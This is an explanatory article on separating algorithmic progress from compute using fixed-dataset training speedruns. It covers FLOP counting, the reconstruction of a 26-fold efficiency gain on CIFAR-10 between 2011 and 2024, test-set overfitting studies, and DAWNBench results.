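# Separating algorithmic progress from compute with fixed-dataset training speedruns

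## How training compute is counted and what a speedrun holds fixed

In machine learning, algorithmic progress means changes in method that let a neural network reach the same score with less computation, or a higher score with the same computation. Benchmark scores also rise because developers buy more chips, manufacturers build faster ones, and people collect more and better data. All of these usually happen in the same years, so rising scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

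A training speedrun is an open contest that removes most causes of improvement other than better algorithms. Everyone trains on the same dataset with the same hardware, and the winner is whoever reaches a set score in the least time. The contests are small, using thumbnail photographs or a language model the size of one from 2019, and a winning run now takes seconds or minutes. Some of the gains are still large. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a program that beat the best accuracy of 2011 with a twenty-sixth of the computation. To judge a figure like that, readers need to know how people count computation and what the contest rules leave out.

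### Training, testing and CIFAR-10

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image network may have two million of them, and a large language model has hundreds of billions. The network takes an example, such as the colour values of a photograph, and produces a score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the parameters until the right answer usually gets the highest score.

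Training happens in small steps. The program takes a batch of examples from the training set, computes the network's answers (the forward pass) and measures how wrong they are with a single number, the loss. It then works backward through the network to find how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly (the backward pass). A rule called the optimizer uses this information to adjust every parameter slightly, and the program repeats the process with the next batch. One trip through the whole training set is an epoch.

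A network could do well on its training set by memorising it, so researchers report its score on examples held out of training, called the test set. For images the score is normally accuracy, the share of test examples the network gets right. For language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), it is usually the loss. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The target in the best-known language speedrun is a loss of 3.28. Since e^3.28 is about 27, this corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

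Most of the image speedruns use CIFAR-10, a dataset that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made by labelling part of a larger collection of tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so random guessing scores 10%, and each test image counts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the full download is about 163 megabytes.

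### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. Almost all the work in a network consists of multiplying an input by a parameter and adding the product to a running sum, so each connection takes two FLOPs per example. Some authors count the pair as one operation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts two, as chip makers do. Anyone comparing two papers has to check first that they count the same way, because a mismatch creates or hides a factor of two unrelated to the methods.

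A layer that connects N inputs to M outputs therefore needs about 2 × N × M FLOPs. Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of parameters at every position in the image. A layer that applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to a three-colour CIFAR-10 image has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 parameters. It uses each one at all 1,024 pixel positions, so it needs 2 × 1,728 × 1,024 FLOPs, or about 3.5 million.

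That covers the forward pass. In the backward pass the program needs two results for each layer: how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's input, which it hands back to the layer before. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass took. Forward and backward together thus cost three times the forward pass, and

training compute ≈ 3 × forward FLOPs per example × examples × epochs.

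Epoch AI's guide treats the assumption that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass as a heuristic. The first layer, for example, has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as its forward pass.

Jordan's figures illustrate the formula. The 94% program trains on 50,000 images for 9.9 epochs, or 495,000 image passes, and uses 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. That is about 7.3 × 10⁸ FLOPs per pass, of which a third, 2.4 × 10⁸, is for the forward pass. The network has 1.97 million parameters, so each is used in about 60 multiplications per image on average.

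Language models are simpler to count, since most parameters do one multiplication and one addition per token. Two FLOPs, times three for the backward pass, gives the rule that people in the field quote most often:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token counts again each time the model trains on it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the group's rules for its database of models, contains the numbers for a check. It works through the 2017 translation model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding up the layers one at a time gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for 7.5 billion tokens. The short rule, with all 210 million parameters, gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸, about a third too much. The excess comes from 62 million parameters that sit in embedding tables, where the program looks numbers up and multiplies nothing. Without them the rule gives 6.7 ×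 10¹⁸. The rule also ignores the operations by which a transformer compares tokens with one another, and these grow with the length of the text. None of this matters much when someone claims a hundredfold gain. It matters a good deal when the claim is 1.3-fold.

### From operations to seconds

A speedrun measures time, and time follows from the count:

time = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation).

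Peak speed is the rate on the manufacturer's data sheet multiplied by the number of chips. For Nvidia's H100, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives a rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, or at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a program achieves. It stays below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and because the sizes of a network's layers rarely suit the hardware exactly. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50%.

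The language speedrun's starting point falls in that range. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), the contest's page of rules and records, starts from a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that took 45 minutes to train on 10 billion tokens with eight H100s. The model has 124 million parameters, so the rule of six gives 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At full speed, eight H100s could have done 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in 45 minutes, so utilisation was about 35%.

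Better algorithms reduce the training compute, either because the network needs fewer examples to reach the score or because each example takes less compute. Better or additional hardware raises the peak speed, and software engineering raises utilisation. Jordan isolated this last effect by publishing two versions of the 94% program that do the same mathematics. One of them first passes through a compiler, which rearranges the work to suit the chip. Both use 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, but the compiled version takes 3.29 seconds instead of 3.83, so the chip's working speed rises from about 94 to 109 trillion FLOP per second.

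The terms are harder to separate than the formula suggests. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers raises the peak speed of the same chip without changing the FLOP count. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) left out gains from lower precision and better utilisation, and gave this as one reason why its figures might be too low. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, engineers also have to work hard just to keep utilisation constant as chips get faster and training spreads over more of them. The formula counts the gains from that work as hardware growth.

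Researchers often use the formula in reverse to estimate the training compute of a model whose developer published few details. For an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI multiplied the time by a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If the true utilisation was 0.5, the estimate should be 1.35 × 10²². Even the hardware and training time for GPT-4 come from second-hand reports, and Epoch AI gives its estimate a confidence grade that allows an error of about 31-fold in either direction. Speedrunners publish their code, so anyone can count the operations directly, which is probably the best reason to take such small contests seriously as evidence.

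### The efficiency gain at a given score

Let C_old(A) be the training compute that an old method needs to reach score A, and C_new(A) the compute that a new method needs. The efficiency gain at A is

gain(A) = C_old(A) ÷ C_new(A).

Headlines generally omit the A in brackets. In an invented example, an old method has an error rate of 12 + 40/√C percent and a new one has 4 + 16/√C percent, where C is compute in units of 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Both improve with more compute, but the old method levels off at 88% accuracy and the new one at 96%.

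| Accuracy | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4 | 0.33 | 12 |
| 80% | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 84% | 100 | 1.8 | 56 |
| 86% | 400 | 2.6 | 156 |
| 88% | never reached | 4 | undefined |
| 92% | never reached | 16 | undefined |

One person could call the new method 12 times as efficient as the old one and another could say 156 times, and both would be right, because the ratio depends on the target score. At 88% and above the ratio is undefined, since the old method can't reach those scores with any amount of compute. The methods can also be compared at equal compute. With 25 units, the old method reaches 80% and the new one 92.8%. If the old method also levelled off at 96%, the new one would be 6.25 times as efficient at every score, and a single figure would describe the change fairly.

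Real curves have similar problems. Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against FLOPs for several networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet, from 2014, beat the 2012 network AlexNet at every amount of compute. VGG-11 ended with higher accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach every accuracy level that AlexNet reached. By the definition above, its gain over AlexNet is below 1 at all of those levels and undefined above them, although most people would call VGG-11 the better network.

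The gain may also be scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute because one curve is steeper than the other, even if neither levels off. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of language network. The gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

In practice researchers choose a score that the old method reached. A measurement that starts from AlexNet therefore leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown point out that its accuracy was new in 2012, and that earlier methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it, if they could have matched it at all. Trying to include that advance can produce astronomical ratios that mean very little, and in such cases they advise looking at the whole curve. Effective compute, which is training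 compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a base year, has the same problem. Hernandez and Brown estimate that it grew 7.5-million-fold for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, but they take the efficiency gain from a single score on ImageNet.

### The rules of a speedrun

The rules of a speedrun fix the choice of A, the dataset and the hardware. On fixed hardware, a shorter training time can come only from fewer FLOPs, better utilisation or a faster number format. The time alone does not separate these, so someone still has to count the FLOPs. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* does this for the language speedrun, using counts estimated by AI models. It attributes nearly all of the speedup to fewer FLOPs, and a factor of about 1.1 to everything else.

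Earlier contests fixed less. DAWNBench, which began in 2017, set a target accuracy but let entrants choose their hardware, and it scored cost in dollars as well as time (*Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, 2018). Hernandez and Brown report that entrants cut the cost of reaching one ImageNet target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, but the largest reduction in FLOPs they found at that level of accuracy was tenfold. Cost in dollars reflects faster chips, cheaper cloud services and better utilisation as well as better algorithms.

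AlgoPerf, a more recent benchmark, also fixes the model and loss function. Each of its nine tasks comes with these as well as a dataset, a target and a time limit, according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), so entrants compete only on the training algorithm. In an ordinary speedrun, contestants freely redesign the network.

The dataset is fixed, but programs may use less of it, and the contest rewards them for doing so. By late 2025 the language speedrun's record-holding programs needed 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion for the starting program. Contestants may not, however, alter the stream of tokens. In January 2025 one of them reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than any official record at the time, by changing how the text was split into tokens. *Modded-NanoGPT* lists the run as notable but outside the rules.

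Results vary a little from run to run, so the target applies to an average. Jordan requires a mean accuracy of at least 94% over repeated runs. The language speedrun requires enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28, though entries that change only the engineering are exempt from this test. Jordan starts timing when the program first gets access to the training data and stops when it has produced its predictions for the test images. The measured time excludes warming up the chip on dummy data. It also excludes compiling, which can take several minutes for a run of three seconds.

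The largest omission from a speedrun's time is search compute, which is used for the experiments that led to the winning program. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records in the language speedrun up to March 2026 and noted that the list leaves out failed attempts. Prime Intellect, an AI company, released the logs of about 10,000 runs by AI agents on a related track that fixes everything except the optimizer, which gives some idea of how many failed attempts there can be. The usual efficiency figures also leave out search compute. OpenAI says in its account of Hernandez and Brown's results that they cover the final training run and not the total cost of development. AlgoPerf is the exception, since its timings include all the tuning that a method needs for a particular task (*Accelerating Neural Network Training*, 2025).

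Contestants can also tune their programs to the target accuracy. A program for 94% only has to reach 94%, and Jordan wrote separate ones for 95% and 96%, with wider networks and longer training. These use 1.4 × 10¹⁵ and 7.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, so reaching 96% takes 20 times as much compute as reaching 94%. Such tuning can change a measured gain considerably. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule by which the optimizer's steps shrink during training, the efficiency they measured for newer networks often rose two- to fourfold, while final accuracy hardly changed. Jordan calls CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images a validation set, the usual name for held-out examples that developers consult while choosing settings. Developers have used the same images this way for years, so a small part of a record may come from settings that fit those images in particular.

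The speedrun also doesn't fix the amount of computation at test time. Jordan's program evaluates each test image six times, in slightly shifted and mirrored copies, and averages the outputs. This work counts toward the measured time, which limits the number of copies, but the formula for training compute doesn't include it. With one evaluation per image, the same network scores 93.2%, which is the fairer number to compare with an older result that also used one.

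## CIFAR-10 in 2011 and 2024

At the start of 2011, the most accurate published program for CIFAR-10 labelled 80.5% of the test images correctly. Jordan's 2024 program labels 94% correctly using a twenty-sixth of the training compute, and Jordan credits the improvement "entirely to algorithmic progress". Both programs learned from the same 50,000 images and the newer one used less compute, so neither extra data nor extra compute can explain the improvement. This argument is right as far as it goes, but it depends on a FLOP count that Jordan gives without showing the calculation, and on a test set that researchers had tuned their programs against since 2009.

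The older program came from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described code for training convolutional networks on graphics cards, which ran 10 to 60 times as fast as the group's version for ordinary processors. On CIFAR-10 their best design got 19.51% of the test images wrong, averaged over five runs, compared with the previous record of 20.40%. They chose which version of each network to keep by its errors on the training images, so the 80.5% accuracy wasn't inflated by picking the version that did best on the test set. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) lists a better 2011 result from another group, with 18.50% wrong, so Jordan's "2011" means the beginning of that year.

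### Rebuilding the 26-fold figure

The 2011 report gives enough detail to count the operations. The network has three convolutional layers. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of outputs called a map, and the best design has 300 maps per layer. After each convolution, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small square of a map, which shrinks the map and needs no multiplications. The network ends with three fully connected layers with 300, 100 and 10 outputs.

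The filters are all 3 by 3 and stay inside the image, so the first layer turns a 32 by 32 image into maps of 30 by 30. Pooling reduces these to 10 by 10. The next convolution gives 8 by 8, pooling 4 by 4, and the last convolution 2 by 2. If every map in one layer feeds every map in the next, the multiply-adds for one forward pass are:

- first convolution: 30 × 30 × 300 × 3 × 9 = 7.3 million
- second convolution: 8 × 8 × 300 × 300 × 9 = 51.8 million
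- third convolution: 2 × 2 × 300 × 300 × 9 = 3.2 million
- the last three layers together: 0.1 million

The total is 62.5 million. Doubling it to get FLOPs and tripling that to include the backward pass gives 375 million FLOPs per image. With 50,000 images and 500 epochs,

375 million × 50,000 × 500 = 9.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs,

and dividing by Jordan's 3.6 × 10¹⁴ gives 26.

The match suggests that Jordan counted the same way, but the calculation is a reconstruction, and two of its inputs are guesses. The first is the number of epochs, 500. Cireşan and colleagues mention that number only for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where the optimizer's step size falls from 0.001 to 0.00003 over 500 epochs. For CIFAR-10 they give the same starting step size and reduction of 0.7% per epoch. Since 0.001 × 0.993⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.00003, 500 is a sensible guess.

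Some runs may still have ended sooner. The laboratory stopped training its 2012 networks once they made no errors on the undistorted training images. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the 2011 networks reached that point within 3 to 6 epochs, though NORB has far less variety than CIFAR-10. The ratio would fall in proportion to the number of epochs, to 13 for 250 epochs and about 5 for 100. At 19 epochs, the 2011 program would have used as little compute as the 2024 one.

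The other guess is that every map feeds every map in the next layer. For MNIST, the group left out many connections at random to save time, and they don't say whether they did so for CIFAR-10. If half the connections between convolutional layers were missing, the ratio would be about 15. Going from 200 to 400 maps per layer raised their time per epoch 3.5-fold, from 248 to 875 seconds. The FLOPs should rise 3.7-fold if all maps are connected, but only double if each map draws on a fixed number of others. But the timings would fit just as well if a fixed share of the connections were missing, so they don't confirm that all were present.

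The saving comes from processing far fewer images. At 500 epochs, the 2011 network processes 25 million images, counting repeats, while Jordan's 2024 network processes 495,000, about 50 times fewer. The 2024 network uses more compute per image, 727 million FLOPs against 375 million, although the two networks are nearly the same size, with about 1.75 million parameters in 2011 and 1.97 million in 2024. The 2024 network does more computation per parameter because it shrinks its feature maps more gradually and so applies each filter at more positions.

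### Why more compute would hardly have helped in 2011

Cireşan and colleagues also trained narrower and wider versions of their network, which gives a rough curve of accuracy against compute for the 2011 method. The table also includes the laboratory's 2012 networks. Compute is estimated using the FLOP count above, assuming 500 epochs and full connection throughout.

| Program | Test accuracy | Forward multiply-adds per image | Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of 2024 program |
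|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 100 maps per layer | 79.7% | 8.6 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6 |
| 2011, 200 maps | 80.1% | 29 million | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| 2011, 300 maps | 80.5% | 62 million | 9.4 × 10¹⁵ | 26 |
| 2011, 400 maps | 80.5% | 108 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 45 |
| 2012, one network | 84.1% | 92 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 38 |
| 2012, eight networks averaged | 88.8% | 739 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 310 |
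| 2024 | 94.0% | 118 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |

Going from 100 maps to 400 increased compute more than twelvefold but lowered the error rate only from 20.26% to 19.54%. The average error rate did not improve between 300 maps (19.51%) and 400 (19.54%), and individual runs varied by about 0.17 points. Changes in method lowered the error rate much more. Shifting the training images by small random amounts cut the 100-map network's error rate from 28.87% to 20.26%, while the time per epoch rose from 93 seconds to 111. A year later, Cireşan and colleagues reduced the error rate of a single network to 15.91% by adding a convolutional layer and using random scaling, rotation and larger shifts. That network needed about one and a half times as many FLOPs per image as the 300-map design.

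Because the curve is so flat, the ratio depends heavily on which network is used as the baseline. The 2024 program uses 26 times less compute than the 300-map network, but only 3.6 times less than the 100-map network, which is 0.75 points worse. Jordan made the natural choice of the 300-map network, which held the record but used seven times as much compute as the 100-map network.

Neither number is the efficiency gain at a fixed score, because the 2024 program trains past 80.5% to 94%. It would surely need less compute to reach only 80.5%, so 26 is a lower bound on the gain at that score. We can't tell from Jordan's results how much higher the true gain is. Jordan's three programs, at 94%, 95% and 96%, lie close to a straight line when compute and error rate are both on logarithmic scales, but extending that line back to 80.5% gives the absurd prediction that the method would need to see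 only about a hundred images.

The two runs also had different goals, which may make 26 too high. Jordan tuned for speed and stopped as soon as the average reached 94%, whereas Cireşan and colleagues wanted accuracy and had no reason to save compute. In their 2012 paper, they trained on MNIST for around 800 epochs but reported little improvement after 500. Running the 2011 method as a speedrun, with the fewest epochs that still gave 80.5%, might well have cut its compute severalfold. So 26 is a firm lower bound only if the published run used about as little compute as the 2011 method allowed.

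The 2011 method may be unable to reach 94% accuracy with any finite amount of compute, in which case the gain at 94% is undefined. The width experiments give no evidence that a network of a thousand maps would get below 19% error. The only use of extra compute that clearly helped was training several networks and averaging their predictions. In 2012 this reduced error from an average of 17.42% for eight individual networks to 11.21% for the eight combined. A similar proportional cut would bring the 2011 networks to about 87% accuracy, still 7 points short.

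### Three days and three seconds

Training time fell about 80,000-fold, far more than the 26-fold reduction in FLOPs. Cireşan and colleagues report 532 seconds per epoch for the 300-map network, or 266,000 seconds (3.1 days) for 500 epochs. Jordan's compiled program takes 3.29 seconds. The remaining factor of about 3,100 comes from computing faster, at roughly 109 trillion FLOP per second in 2024 compared with 35 billion in 2011. This factor is more reliable than the 26 because it doesn't depend on the number of epochs.

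To divide it between hardware and utilisation, we need the chips' peak speeds. The 2011 group had two GeForce GTX 480 cards and two GTX 580s, which peak at about 1.34 and 1.58 trillion FLOP per second per card in 32-bit arithmetic. They don't say which card did the timed runs. Jordan used an A100, for which NVIDIA lists 19.5 trillion FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores, which are circuits made for multiplying matrices. His program uses 16-bit numbers for nearly everything. Assuming each 2011 network trained on a single GTX 580, the split is as follows.

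| Source of the speedup | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer FLOPs | 26 |
| Higher peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic | 12 |
| 16-bit numbers and tensor cores | 16 |
| Higher utilisation (2.2% to 35%) | 16 |
| Product | about 80,000 |

With the GTX 480 the hardware factors come to 230 instead of 200, and the utilisation factor to 13.

The 2.2% figure somewhat understates the 2011 code's utilisation, because the epoch times include moving data and testing the network on all the training and test images, which adds 60,000 forward passes to every epoch. If those passes count as useful work, the card was doing 49 billion FLOP per second and utilisation was still only a little over 3%. This is probably mainly because the program updated its parameters after every image, and one small image doesn't provide enough parallel work for hundreds of processors. The program made 25 million updates over a full run,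 while Jordan's processes 1,024 images at a time and makes 476.

This makes method hard to separate from engineering. Training with large batches uses more of a chip's capacity, but a network trained with 476 updates has to learn far more from each one, and researchers had to find methods that made this work. The FLOP count doesn't capture the better utilisation those methods allowed, or the benefit of discovering that networks train well with 16-bit numbers. Under a broader definition than the usual one, algorithmic progress would account for a factor of more than 26 out of the 80,000.

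Changing only the program or only the hardware shows the size of each effect. If the 2011 laboratory had run Jordan's program at the speed its own code achieved, 35 billion FLOP per second, training would have taken under three hours instead of three days and reached 94% accuracy. The 2011 program would have taken about a minute and a half on an A100 running at 109 trillion FLOP per second, and reached 80.5%. That time is optimistic, because a program that updates after every image could not get near that speed on an A100.

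### A fresh test set

All these accuracies were measured on the same 10,000 test images, which developers had used for years when choosing their methods. Some of the 13.5 points gained since 2011 could therefore come from adaptive overfitting, in which the chosen methods improve accuracy on those images but not on new ones.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested for this with a new test set. CIFAR-10's creators had picked their images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails sorted under about 75,000 search keywords, and had left many suitable images unused. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords in each class. This step mattered because the common keywords are not always the obvious ones; for airplanes, the most common is "stealth_bomber". One author then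 took the role of the original student labellers and selected about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions. Another took the role of the supervising researchers and removed doubtful images. From the rest, they drew about 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

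They then tested 30 published models, and every one did worse. Typical networks from the middle of the 2010s fell from about 93% to 85%. The best fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, and a simple method in the style of 2011, which used random filters, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. In a larger follow-up, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, fitted a line to the CIFAR-10 results:

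new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. One is chance, which with 2,000 images moves a score by only about 1.2 points either way. Another is the adaptivity gap, the part due to tuning on the old test images. The third is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are slightly harder despite the care taken. Separating the effect of tuning from that of harder images requires comparing a series of models. Later models had more years of tuning behind them, so they should have lost the most if tuning were the main cause, but they lost the least, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are a little harder for the models and that overfitting explains little of the drop.

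Recht and colleagues tested neither the 2011 network nor any speedrun program, but two of the models they did test have similar accuracies. An AlexNet trained without shifting or flipping the images scored 82.0% on the old test set and 68.9% on the new one, while a 164-layer ResNet scored 94.2% and 85.9%. The gap between them therefore grew from 12.2 points to 17.0. On the fitted line, the gap between the programs Jordan compared also widens, with 80.5% becoming about 63% and 94% about 86%, though 80.5% is slightly below the range that Recht and colleagues tested.

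The gap between AlexNet and the ResNet was larger on the new images in percentage points, but smaller as a ratio of error rates. AlexNet made 3.1 times as many errors as the ResNet on the old images and 2.2 times as many on the new ones. Whether the progress turned out larger than it had seemed therefore depends on the measure, but the ResNet stays clearly ahead by either one on images nobody had tuned for, which is what matters for Jordan's argument.

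This test could have missed overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since the ranking and the slope would look as they do. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that ruling it out would probably take a new sample from exactly the original distribution. An experiment in their 2018 paper comes fairly close. They split the 50,000 training images into five parts, trained on four of them plus the official test set, and tested on the fifth, which researchers had never used for scoring. A model that scored 93.0% on the official test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, and the best model went from 97.1% to between 97.2% and 97.4%. If years of tuning had fitted these designs to the official test set, the scores should have dropped.

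About 800 of the official test images closely resemble a training image, and models get almost all of those right, but this accounts for at most one point of the gap between the old and new test sets. Retuning a model's settings on the new images raised its score only from 85.25% to 85.84%, so tuning directly on a test set gained about half a point, far less than 13.5 points.

Another group later built a second replacement, CIFAR-10.2, from Tiny Images using different human labellers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes this set and treats both replacements as examples of a small data shift caused by labellers' choices. More broadly, it finds that accuracy on the original kind of data correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted data, which agrees with the pattern in Recht and colleagues' results.

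Speedruns might overfit the test set more than ordinary research does. Because a run takes only a few seconds, a developer can average over hundreds of runs and keep a change worth 0.02 points, which is far too small to detect in a single run. Some changes that small may well suit the test images by accident. To check, Jordan applied the 96% program to other datasets without retuning it and compared it with published results for ResNet-18, a standard network. With no masking of image patches during training, the program scored 79.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, against 77.5% for ResNet-18. On CINIC-10, which adds pictures from ImageNet, it scored 87.8% against 87.6%, and on photographs of house numbers the two were level.

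Jordan points out that the speedrun program had an unfair advantage in these comparisons because it averaged its predictions over several views of each test image and ResNet-18 did not. On CIFAR-10, this averaging adds about 0.4 points to the 96% program's accuracy, enough to account for its small lead on CINIC-10. Its lead on CIFAR-100 is probably too large to explain this way. The results are good evidence that the program doesn't work only on CIFAR-10. They are weaker evidence about the 94% program, which Jordan did not put through the same test.

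Using six views of each test image also slightly inflates the improvement since 2011. With the 94% program's single-view score of 93.2%, the improvement is 12.7 points instead of 13.5. The six views take about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, 4% as much as training.

### The experiments behind the programs

The figure of 26 compares single training runs and excludes the compute spent searching for either design. Cireşan and colleagues list results for 61 networks on CIFAR-10. Training each for 500 epochs would have taken about 77 days in total on a single card, 25 times as long as one run of the winning design, not counting any failed trials. The search behind Jordan's program included many people's work over many years, and no one has a total for the compute it used. With search included, reaching 94% almost certainly took more compute than reaching 80.5%.

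Faster hardware made that search practical. In 2011, training such networks had only just become feasible. Based on the speedups the group measured, their three-day run would have taken between one and six months on an ordinary processor. A graphics card just one generation newer ran their code two to three times as fast. Jordan calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes about 133 training runs, which would have taken more than a year with the 2011 program on a 2011 card but take minutes with the 94% program.

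Several parts of Jordan's program also came from research on much larger problems. Its stacks of small filters follow VGG, a 2014 network for ImageNet, and it relies on batch normalization, a 2015 technique for rescaling the values inside a network that its inventors tested on ImageNet. Those experiments needed far more computation than anything on CIFAR-10. Jordan's "entirely" is therefore fair about the two training runs but would be wrong about how people found the methods. The 2024 program would have run in an afternoon on 2011 chips, but if chips had stayed at that speed, probably no one would have discovered it by 2024.

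## The race to 94% on CIFAR-10

In October 2017, the first entries in a new training contest took two and a half hours or more to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. By the end of 2024 the record was 2.59 seconds, and it has since fallen below two. Going from two and a half hours to 2.59 seconds is a speedup of about 3,500 times, but part of it came from hardware, because contestants moved to newer chips twice and some used eight chips at once. Many entries ran on the same kind of chip, and Jordan measured how much each feature of the later programs contributed, which helps separate the effects of method and hardware.

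### DAWNBench, 2017 to 2020

A Stanford University research group called DAWN ran the contest, DAWNBench. Its organisers, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues, objected that benchmarks of the time measured things like how long it took to process one batch of data, which doesn't guarantee an accurate network. Using less precise numbers, for instance, may speed up each batch but increase the number of batches required. DAWNBench therefore timed training from the start until the network reached a fixed accuracy. For CIFAR-10 the target was 94% on the test set, which Jordan notes is also the accuracy the researcher Andrej Karpathy reported in 2011 for a human labelling the images.

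Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* ranks training runs separately by time and by cost on public cloud machines. Entrants could choose any network, software and hardware. The first round closed in April 2018. The organisers then accepted entries continuously until 27 March 2020, though they reviewed only those that would make the top five of a ranking, according to Stanford DAWN's *Announcing Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench* (2018).

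Most of the leading entries ran on Nvidia's V100, so multiplying each entry's time by its number of chips gives a rough way to compare them. The figures below come from the contest's full results, Stanford DAWN's *cifar10 training*. David Page's second program never appeared there, so its time comes from Jordan.

| Date | Entrant | V100s | Seconds | Chip-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ben Johnson | 1 | 341 | 341 |
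| April 2018 | fast.ai | 1 | 405 | 405 |
| April 2018 | fast.ai | 8 | 174 | 1,392 |
| November 2018 | David Page | 1 | 75 | 75 |
| May 2019 | Baidu | 1 | 72 | 72 |
| May 2019 | Baidu | 8 | 45 | 360 |
| October 2019 | Kakao Brain | 1 | 58 | 58 |
| October 2019 | Kakao Brain | 4 | 28 | 112 |
| 2019 | David Page, outside the contest | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| December 2019 | Serrano and colleagues | 8 | 10 | 80 |
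| January 2020 | Ajay Uppili Arasanipalai | 4 | 11 | 44 |

The organisers' own best entry had taken 2 hours 32 minutes on a P100, the V100's predecessor, so the first round ended with a 52-fold speedup. A team from fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, won both the speed and the cost ranking but needed a different entry for each, as Howard (2018) reports in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*. The team's program ran only 2.3 times as fast on eight chips as on one, and the eight-chip run cost $1.18 instead of $0.26.

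Comparing chip-seconds across such entries can mislead. *ResNet9*, a blog post from Lambda, which sells computing for AI, credited Page's first entry with an "over 16-fold improvement in the FLOPs efficiency" over fast.ai's. Nobody had counted the FLOPs, and the figure is roughly the ratio of chip-seconds between Page's one chip and fast.ai's eight. Much of that ratio reflects how inefficiently the eight chips worked together. Page's entry was 4.5 times as fast as the best earlier entry on a single V100.

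Dollar costs are also a poor guide to algorithmic progress. Baidu's single-chip entry was 4% faster than Page's on the same model of chip, but it cost $0.02 and Page's cost $0.06. Nearly all of that difference must come from the prices the two cloud services charged.

The last winner, a team led by Santiago Akle Serrano, adapted Page's second program to eight chips. Their version finished in 10 seconds but used three times as many chip-seconds as Page. Arasanipalai came second, in 11 seconds on four chips. For anyone interested in methods, the best result of the DAWNBench years was Page's 26 seconds, which the official ranking doesn't include. It was 13 times as fast as Johnson's entry on the same kind of chip about a year earlier.

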